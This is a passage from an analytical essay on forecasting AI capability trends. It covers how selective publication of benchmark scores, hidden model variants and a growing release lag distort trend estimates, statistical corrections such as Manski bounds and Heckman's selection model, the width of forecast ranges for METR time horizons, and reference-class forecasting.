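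They also re-estimated the trend 100 times, dropping some of the benchmarks at random each time. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks at random imitates the harmless kind of missing data, as do their simulations, in which each simulated model was scored on a randomly chosen quarter of the tests.

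Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested a faster item response method on simulated data, varying how many scores were missing and in what pattern. The method was consistently at least as accurate as its competitors. This is limited reassurance, because some of the competitors minimise the same error over the same observed scores and would share any bias from the missing ones.

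Anthropic's in-house version of the index is also weak in how it connects internal results to public ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the company uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but only a small number of shared models and tests link these to Epoch AI's public data. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its scores on them provide little information about its ability. On ARC-AGI, the formula gives 98.4% for a model with an index score of 165 and 99.8% for one at 175.

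How the scales are linked can change whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview was ahead on Anthropic's index, but Todd notes that outside estimates of its public ECI score put it on trend. A reader replied that both figures are based on the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to the public scale.

### Publishing only the good scores

Some corrections need only a formula and an assumption about the company's rule. Suppose a company's test results are spread around a true average μ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that it publishes only the results above a cutoff c. *Censored and Truncated Data*, a textbook chapter, gives the average of what remains:

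published average = μ + σ × λ((c − μ) / σ), where λ(x) = φ(x) / (1 − Φ(x))

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The ratio λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. If the company publishes only above-average results, x is 0 and λ is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.8, so the published average is about 0.8 standard deviations too high.

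The slope of the trend survives if the company always uses this rule, but not if the rule gets stricter. Suppose the true average rises by 15 points a year, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the company becomes choosier each year:

| Year | True average | Company publishes results above | Share published | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 standard deviation below average | 84% | 131.4 |
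| 2 | 145 | the average | 50% | 149.0 |
| 3 | 160 | 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 167.6 |

The published trend rises by 18.1 points a year, a fifth faster than the true trend. It also seems to accelerate, gaining 17.6 points in the first year and 18.6 in the second, although the true rate was constant.

Selection also makes the data look more precise than they are, because the company has left out the results on one side of the bell curve. With a cutoff at the average, the published results have only about 60% of the original standard deviation. A forecaster who took both the average and the noise from the published results would get an estimate that is too high and a range around it that is too narrow.

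A forecaster who knows the rule can easily undo the mistakes. In year 2 the published results average 149.0 with a standard deviation of about 3. Dividing 3 by 0.6 gives the original standard deviation of 5, and subtracting 0.8 × 5 from 149.0 gives the true average of 145. But nobody outside the company knows the rule, and companies probably don't follow one this mechanical.

### The best of many variants

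A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score gets a boost from luck. If the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, the best score will on average exceed their true level by about 0.56 standard deviations for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27, the number Meta tested before Llama 4. On a leaderboard where luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 15 points above its true level.

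The boost from reporting only the best variant grows slowly with the number tested. Going from five variants to ten adds only 0.38 standard deviations, so companies would have to multiply the number they test every year to distort a trend's slope for long. The more likely effect is a one-time jump when a company starts testing many variants.

The boost from picking the best score is smaller for real variants because they aren't independent. Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, and selection gains nothing from luck that all the scores share. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the boost is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten variants, it falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.13 at a correlation of 0.46 and to 0.49 at 0.90.

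Those two correlations come from the same family of models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which had 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 arithmetic word problems. Counting every question equally, the variants had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and most of the chance variation in such an average comes from the benchmark with the fewest questions. GSM8K accounted for 91% of it. The variants' results were much less correlated on GSM8K, so the correlation of their average scores was only 0.46.

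Even that figure depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. An outsider trying to correct for a company's hidden variants cannot see them, so the plausible corrections cover most of the range between these figures.

### A growing release lag

Late releases need a different formula. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves at a steady rate b, and that the best public model at time t is as good as the best internal model was L(t) months earlier. The public score is then the internal trend read at the earlier date:

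public score at time t = a + b × (t − L(t))

The slope of the public line follows from this:

public slope = b × (1 − dL/dt)

The term dL/dt is the rate at which the lag grows. If the lag grows from 2 months to 6 over one year, dL/dt is 4/12, or one third, and the public trend rises at only two thirds of the true pace. The table calculates the pace inside the companies from a public trend of 18 ECI points a year.

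| Change in the lag over one year | Public slope as a share of the true slope | True pace if the public pace is 18 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| shortens by 4 months | 133% | 13.5 |
| no change | 100% | 18 |
| lengthens by 2 months | 83% | 21.6 |
| lengthens by 4 months | 67% | 27 |
| lengthens by 6 months | 50% | 36 |

The same formula applies to the logarithm of time horizons. If the public horizon doubles every 4 months while the lag grows by 4 months a year, the internal horizon doubles about every 2.7 months.

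A long data series gives some protection. If the lag grows from 2 months to 6 over four years instead of one, the public trend understates the speed of progress by only a twelfth. The lag most distorts estimates of the recent pace, which is the part of the trend forecasters care about most.

There are reasons to expect the lag to grow. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected a public release. One participant expected companies to hold back a large model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Weaker public models would affect the trend in the same way as older ones. Other participants mentioned commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting, which would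 keep the lag short. This is a small sample of opinions about the future, so it supports trying a growing lag in a forecast but not any particular growth rate.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Manski's approach starts from no assumption at all about the missing data. Suppose a forecaster has seen 60% of a model's scores on a set of tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and they average 0.7. The full average is a weighted sum of the seen and unseen parts:

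full average = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (average of the unseen scores)

Suppose 40% of scores on a 0-to-1 scale are missing and the disclosed scores average 0.70. The full average must then lie between 0.42, if every missing score is 0, and 0.82, if every missing score is 1. The width of this range, 0.40, equals the missing share. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow it, because 40% of the new scores would be missing too.

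Manski derives the bound for a probability instead of an average, so it also works for scales with no upper limit, such as the time horizon. Suppose a company has built ten models and published time horizons for six, three of which are at most 8 hours. Then between 30% and 70% of all ten models have time horizons of at most 8 hours. The share is 30% if all four unpublished time horizons are above 8 hours, and 70% if none are.

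These ranges are valid but often too wide to use. Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the possible scores, so if those averaged 0.5, the average over the whole grid could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The problem is worse for trends. If 60% of scores are visible in two successive years and the visible average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the full average may have risen by as much as 0.46 or fallen by as much as 0.34. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious analysis for surveys in 1954, but later played it down because the errors it allowed for were too large to be useful.

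Manski argues that the data support only a wide range, and that a forecaster who wants a narrower one should state the assumption that narrows it. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. Some assumptions narrow the range with fairly little loss of credibility. If the forecaster assumes only that unseen scores are no better on average than seen ones, the range of 0.42 to 0.82 becomes 0.42 to 0.70. Also assuming that they are at most 0.2 worse on average gives 0.62 to 0.70.

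That first assumption is reasonable for a public model's benchmark scores but not for unreleased models, which may well be stronger than anything public. Without assumptions, public data gives only a lower bound on the frontier. The best model in existence is at least as good as the best public one, provided the public score is accurate, but the public data doesn't limit how much better it might be.

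### Heckman's selection model

Analysts use a selection model to try to estimate a single value by modelling both the score and the decision to publish it. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version for labour economics, where researchers see wages only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) showed that selection bias behaves like a variable missing from a regression, and that the analyst can estimate this variable and add it to the regression.

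The model has two equations. Applied to AI scores, they look like this:

a score is published if w·γ + u > 0

score = x·β + ε

The first equation describes publishing. The list w contains whatever affects the decision, γ contains the weights on those factors, and u is everything about the decision that outsiders can't see. In the second equation, x contains whatever affects the score, β contains its weights, and ε is the part of the score that x doesn't explain. If u and ε are correlated, companies tend to publish scores that are better than an outsider would expect. With correlation ρ, and σ for the standard deviation of ε, the average published score is

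x·β + ρσ × λ(w·γ), where λ(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z)

This λ is again the inverse Mills ratio, here written as a function of a result's probability of publication. It is about 0.29 when that probability is 84%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.53 at 16%. It rises because a result that is published despite a low probability must be more exceptional.

The analyst first estimates each case's chance of publication, using all the published and unpublished cases, and computes λ from it. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression on the published scores with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and subtracting the λ term gives the corrected score.

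This works well only if w includes at least one variable, which economists call an instrument, that affects publication but not the score. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggests a conference's page limit as a candidate for research papers. Suppose two groups of papers are equally good, but the first has a strict limit and reports only 16% of its results, while the second has a generous limit and reports 84%. Their reported scores average 54.6 and 50.9. A page limit doesn't make a method better, so the gap of 3.7 points must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ (1.53 − 0.29) gives ρσ = 3, and subtracting 3 × λ from each group's average gives a true average of 50 for both.

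Without an instrument, the analyst can use only the slight curve in λ to tell whether the first group reports less or is better. This depends on the errors being normally distributed.

Trends over time are especially vulnerable to this problem because the date affects both publication and capability. Suppose companies publish 69% of their results in one year, 50% in the next and 31% in the year after. Then λ rises from 0.51 to 0.80 to 1.14. The bias grows almost linearly over time, as does the progress the forecaster wants to measure, so a regression can hardly separate the two.

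*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviews simulation studies of this weakness and recommends checking first whether λ nearly duplicates the other variables. If it does, a plain regression on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple methods. This situation best describes AI trends, so the standard advice would be to leave the correction out.

Howe's simulations show how much the results depend on the instrument. Howe generated data in which the unobserved parts of the outcome and of selection had a correlation of 0.9, then checked how often 90% intervals contained the true value in regions where selection had hidden most of the data.

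| Method | Intervals containing the truth (should be 90%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% |
| Reweighting by the true selection probabilities | 43.1% |
| Heckman's two steps, with an instrument | 88.9% |
| Heckman's two steps, without an instrument | 40.3% |

Reweighting gives more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear in the data. Even with the exact probabilities, it did worse than no correction, because the few cases that appeared in the hidden regions were the luckiest ones. A variant that estimates both equations at once produced intervals that contained the truth 84.7% of the time without an instrument, but only because they were very wide. Its central estimates were still badly wrong, so a forecaster who checked only how often the intervals contained the truth would have trusted it too much.

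Howe also tried the model on real reporting data from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results from research papers. For each research task, Howe modelled which of the eight most often reported datasets each paper gave results for. There was no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a well-known sign that the data can't identify it. The other fits included estimates of 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. Taken literally, these mean that image researchers publish their better-than-expected results and translation researchers publish their worse-than-expected ones, which is hard to believe. Howe presents the exercise as a caution, not an estimate.

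An instrument for company disclosures would be hard to find. Company size is unsuitable because large companies also build better models. Secrecy has a similar problem, since companies have more to hide when their models are strong. A law requiring publication from a fixed date would be a better candidate, because it could suddenly change what companies publish while capability kept growing as before. Heckman's first step also needs a record of every case that companies could have published, and outsiders don't know how many unreleased models there are.

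### Finding the point where the conclusion flips

In sensitivity analysis, also called tipping-point analysis, the analyst starts with an assumption about the hidden values, makes it gradually less favourable to the conclusion, and notes when the conclusion changes. The method doesn't try to estimate the hidden values, but readers can judge whether an assumption that extreme is plausible.

The model with 60% of its scores visible averages 0.7 on those scores, while a rival that published everything averages 0.62. If the first model's hidden scores also average 0.7, it is ahead. It stays ahead unless they average 0.5 or less, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. Hidden scores that average 0.2 below the visible ones seem quite possible if the company chose what to publish.

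Yang and Chen apply this reasoning to leaderboards. They ask how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how alike the variants are, so they give a curve for each lead instead of a single number. In one example, a lead remains convincing with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27. Across their scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

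They then audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the model ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. Of the other three, the claim for the third-ranked model would not hold if its maker had tested three or more variants. Whether the top-ranked model's lead held up depended on how similar its hidden variants were to each other. So ordinary noise mattered more than hidden selection on this leaderboard, and a trend built from its small differences would be unreliable even if every variant were disclosed.

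The method works on trends as well. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If selective reporting created the whole speed-up, inflation in published scores would have had to grow by 0.337 units a year, or about 0.45 units over the 16 months up to GPT-5's release. They measured a gap of 0.12 units between reported and unreported benchmarks, just over a quarter of the inflation required.

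A shrinking release lag could also make progress seem to speed up. To produce the whole change, the lag would have had to fall by more than 15 months in those 16 months. Companies would have been holding finished models for over a year in early 2024 and releasing them almost immediately by August 2025. Neither explanation is plausible alone, and a combination would still need a large amount of each. Selective disclosure therefore probably didn't create the speed-up, but it could still be partly chance, since the same detection method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated data sets that contained none.

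The opposite conclusion, that AI progress hasn't accelerated, is much easier to overturn. Suppose the public trend stays at 18 points a year. If the release lag grew by 6 months over that year, the true pace inside the companies was 36 points a year. The lag could plausibly grow that much if companies start keeping their best research models to themselves. A speed-up in public scores is therefore fairly good evidence of a real speed-up, but a steady public trend is weak evidence that the pace inside the companies hasn't changed.

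### Whether forecasters use these methods

No published forecast of AI capability trends appears to use a selection model, Manski's bounds or a tipping-point analysis to account for withheld results. The closest applications don't address trends. Yang and Chen analyze leaderboard leads at a single point in time, and Howe's reporting data have no time dimension. Ho and colleagues tested whether reported scores are too high, but not whether the inflation is growing, which a trend forecaster also needs to know.

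Trend forecasters check their work in other ways. Epoch AI compared growth curves using four versions of its data. The first used record-setting models, the second used the main numbered releases of three large companies, the third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth filled in the days between records with a straight line. The fourth version guards against a company seeming to progress faster because it releases models more often. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also removed observations to see whether a different curve would fit best. These checks show how much the result depends on how public scores are treated, but they can't show how a withheld model would have changed it.

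Selection models are the hardest to apply because they need an instrument and a list of the unpublished cases. Tipping-point analysis needs neither, and a forecaster could report it by adding one sentence to an existing trend, such as "this conclusion fails if the release lag grew by more than four months last year". Readers with some knowledge of the companies could then judge whether the lag grew that much.

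## How wide a trend forecast's range should be

Even if companies published every score, the usual method of drawing a range around a trend line would make the range too narrow. Forecasters measure how far past scores fell from the fitted line and extend a band of about that width into the future. That would be right only if they had picked the right kind of curve, knew its slope exactly and had measured every past score without error. All three are doubtful for AI, and mistakes about the curve and the slope matter more the further ahead the forecast goes.

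### The slope

The best evidence on slopes comes from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost histories for 66 of them, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then backtested a forecasting method, which means they applied it only to data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. For every possible starting year in each technology's history, they averaged the yearly changes over the previous five years and extended that average. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

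Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so after a surprising year the cost doesn't return to the old line. The forecaster estimates the steady amount by averaging the last m yearly steps. If K is the typical size of one shock, the expected squared error of a forecast τ steps ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

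The τ term comes from future shocks, whose variances add. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is estimated as the average of m past steps, so its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². The table gives typical errors, in units of K, for a forecast based on eight past steps.

| Steps ahead | Typical error if the slope were known | Typical error with an estimated slope |
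|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

With eight steps of data, a forecast eight steps ahead has a squared error of 8 + 64/8 = 16, so its typical error is 4 times the step-to-step variation. It would be 2.8 times if the slope were known, and a band of constant width would allow for only 1. In general, estimating the slope from m steps of data widens the range for a forecast τ steps ahead by a factor of √(1 + τ/m). With two years of data, a forecast two years ahead needs a range 1.4 times as wide as it would if the slope were known, and a forecast six years ahead needs one twice as wide.

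Observed squared errors were still about double what the formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive shocks and chose its strength to match the errors. The model then fitted well at nearly every forecast distance up to 20 years. With that correlation, the typical error in the eight-step example rises from 4 to about 5.3, or to about 6.2 if the forecaster also allows for having estimated K from the same eight steps.

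Even this is probably optimistic for AI. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones were improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. Their rule dropped nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost rose. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Milk got about 2% cheaper a year, and its cost typically differed from the forecast by about 2% after a year. DNA sequencing got about 57% cheaper a year, and its cost typically differed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Time horizons have been growing several-fold a year, faster than anything in the dataset. They measure ability rather than cost, so the numbers may not carry over, but there is no reason to expect time horizons to be more predictable.

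### The shape of the curve

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that progress stays exponential. Progress could instead flatten into an S-curve (sigmoid) or switch abruptly to a faster or slower exponential rate.

Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% below at 5% of its ceiling and 50% below at its midpoint (the inflection point). METR's horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement can hardly separate the curves before the midpoint. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves for a similar reason, because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The same difficulty is a reason to include S-curves in the forecast's range, because the data can't rule them out.

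In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, which was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair.

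An S-curve's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so this curve's ceiling can be estimated from the models on either side of the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which puts the ceiling at roughly 3 to 3.7 hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, but the interval began just under two hours, so the estimate didn't rule out that ceiling. Two weeks after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon, after a later correction, was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

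Ge and colleagues also had a more careful model, which multiplies one S-curve for base models by another for reasoning. It put the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about July, then levelled off. This model is also doing badly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a human about a work week, and horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace they would have nearly tripled since early June, but an S-curve can at most double after its midpoint. Measurements of tasks this long are rough, so this conclusion is less firm than the one about the simple S-curve.

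The paper's stated goal was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer its own forecast, and it was right on that narrower point. But of the five curves it compared, the simple S-curve had by far the smallest error on past data and was the first to fail. How closely a curve fits past data is a poor guide to how well it will forecast, especially when the curve has an extra parameter that makes it more flexible.

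The blogger Scott Alexander uses the episode in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* to argue against calling S-curves early. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but not that it does so at the moment someone analyses it. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, and solar power forecasts made the same mistake year after year. Someone who predicts a plateau, on this view, should either model what will cause it or use a default for trends nobody understands, known as Lindy's Law. The default is that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has run for T years, the chance that it runs for at least t more is

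T / (T + t)

If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it has lasted seven years so far, so the chance of the trend ending within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Alexander's examples are famous failures, chosen because they failed, and there is no matching count of early predictions of an S-curve that turned out right. Airspeed records, another of the essay's examples, did level off. The 22% figure also depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's index suggests that progress sped up in April 2024. Under that rule, a trend about two years old has a 50% chance of changing again within two years, and the change could be in either direction. So the argument is a strong one against confidently forecasting a plateau, but it doesn't support a narrow range around the recent pace.

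Epoch AI ran the most careful test for a break, comparing eight curves mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. To check how secure the winner was, it reran the comparison with one observation dropped at a time, or a tenth of the days for daily data, and kept any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of reruns. The ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index showed a break, but WeirdML did not.

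WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break there. Epoch AI also suggests that there may be no break because companies have not aimed their recent training at problems with five attempts and no tools. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A forecast about work that is harder to check should therefore give substantial weight to the slower, unbroken line. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

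### The measurements

To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 could do many of the longest tasks, so the test put little upper limit on the estimate, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

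Estimates now depend heavily on individual tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the analysis choices one at a time. The table converts its percentages to hours for Opus 4.6.

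| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Limit all task lengths to 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | about 8 hours (plausibly 5 to 12) |
| Use another reasonable curve | down to about 8 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |

Better results on short tasks can lower the horizon because METR fits its curve on the assumption that a strong model almost never fails a trivial task. A few careless failures therefore flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The private-task result depends on only a few public machine-learning problems where Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems.

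Estimates of task length are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Most of METR's alternative estimates are lower, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

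These errors matter for forecasts because they mostly affect the newest models, so they change the slope of the trend line instead of shifting the whole line. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. An increase to 12 hours in that time means doubling every two months, while an increase to 7.2 hours, the private-task figure, means doubling about every five months. A forecaster who relied on the latest two points could have got either rate from the same test runs.

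METR's suite has since changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated, and in May METR attached its 16-hour warning when it added Claude Mythos Preview. Extending the suite by the old method is expensive because METR pays human testers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on weeks of such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated lengths far beyond the old ones. The longer tasks let the suite measure longer time horizons, but those measurements are probably noisier if the new lengths are guesses rather than timings.

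When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, an open-ended task, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to performance on other work, and company data also suggest this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam converted the benchmark figures from ECI scores rather than using METR measurements, and because the companies chose what internal data to release. Still, a forecaster who uses the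 time horizon to predict real research work needs a much wider range than one who predicts only the next point on METR's chart.

### Building a wider range

Backtesting is the most direct way to correct a range's width, because past errors show how wide the range should have been. A forecaster can make an 80% range for each past date and count how often the actual result fell inside it. If it did so only half the time, the range needs widening. The forecaster should use the scores available at each date, since METR has revised older models' time horizons and nobody in 2024 had the revised numbers.

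AI offers few independent tests of this kind. The time-horizon record covers about seven years, and forecasts made a month apart for the same date will mostly be wrong together. Farmer and Lafond had far more data, but their forecasts also overlapped, so they simulated many copies of their dataset to see how much error to expect by chance. A trend with 15 or 20 record-setters can show that a method is badly overconfident, but not that its range is exactly right.

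Forecasters can also list the analysis choices that a careful critic might have made differently, such as the curve, the starting year and the set of tasks, then run the combinations and report all the results. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 differ only in the year their data starts. The table starts each of them from METR's January estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and counts from that model's release in November 2025.

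| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Date of a 170-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | February 2027 |

METR's November figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, is inside this spread and close to the middle fit. A forecast based only on the shortest doubling time would have been about twice that figure, and one based only on the longest would have been about half of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast 15 to 40 hours by the end of 2026, so the result is at the top of its range. This is one outcome on a changed set of tasks, so it is better evidence for showing all three fits than for preferring the middle one.

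Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four versions of the data, giving 32 fits for each measure, and METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Analysts with confidential access face the same ambiguity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

The spread across analysis choices isn't a probability range, because every fit uses the same data. METR's alternative curves for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5, while the interval from the choice of tasks spanned a factor of 12. A forecaster who reported only the factor of 1.5 would seem far more certain than the evidence allows.

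A forecaster can get a probability range by giving each curve a weight and combining them. The weights can come from backtests, plus some judgment about causes that past data can't show. The essay *METR Time Horizons* offers two candidates, the recent 3.5-month doubling time and a return to 7 months. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the 7-month pace gives 131 hours a year later, and the 3.5-month pace gives 431. A third curve could be a plateau that allows only one more doubling, to 80 hours.

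Suppose the forecaster weights the fast trend at 50%, the slow one at 30% and the plateau at 20%, and each has an 80% range of a factor of 1.5 either way. The fast trend alone would give a range of about 290 to 650 hours, while the combined 80% range is about 75 to 560 hours. These weights are only illustrative, but any substantial weight on the slower curves lowers the bottom of the range by a similar amount.

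Combining curves helps only if they can be wrong in different ways. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily with time, with those from Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Two exponentials fitted to the same published scores will agree even more closely, so adding the second barely widens the range. In the example, the plateau and the slow trend matter more because they would be right in the cases where the fast trend fails.

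## Reference classes and base rates

A trend line and the range around it both come from AI's own record, which is short and partly controlled by companies. A forecaster can also start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how they turned out. The share of cases with a given outcome is the base rate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of this method in 1979 as a remedy for overoptimistic judgment, and forecasters now call it taking the outside view.

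### How the outside view works

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

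The members first took the inside view, basing their guesses on their own plan, resources and obstacles. The expert already knew the facts behind the better forecast but hadn't thought to use them.

Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned reference class forecasting into a procedure for large construction projects. For a road estimated at £100 million, the forecaster first picks a class that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, in this case 172 completed road projects. The forecaster then finds the distribution of cost overruns in that class, where 80% of the roads overran their budgets by 32% or less. Finally, the forecaster places the new road in that distribution. A client who accepts a one-in-five risk of overrunning should budget £132 million, and one who accepts an even chance should budget £115 million.

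The last step is to adjust for how the project differs from its class. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller increase only if the managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) applies the same standard to detailed risk assessments, which should match the class unless there is clear evidence of why this project's risks differ.

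| Project type | Average cost overrun | Increase needed for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Increase needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

Rail passenger numbers fell short of forecasts by an average of 51.4%. Cost forecasts did not become more accurate over the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg had data. If poor data or poor models were the cause, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low, and the errors would have shrunk over time. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism and the deliberate understating of costs to win funding.

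Planners first used reference class forecasting in 2004, for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoter had estimated £255 million plus a 25% allowance, or about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup replaced that with the 57% allowance for rail projects, which raised the estimate to £400 million. Planners have since applied the method to many other projects, including London's £16 billion Crossrail, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

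This is strong evidence that ordinary cost forecasts were biased, but weaker evidence that the corrected ones are accurate, because the tram case shows only that a forecast was adjusted, not that it came true. Flyvbjerg also had a stake in the increases because he devised them for the UK's transport department. He concedes that a method built on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and both caveats apply to AI.

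### One case, many classes

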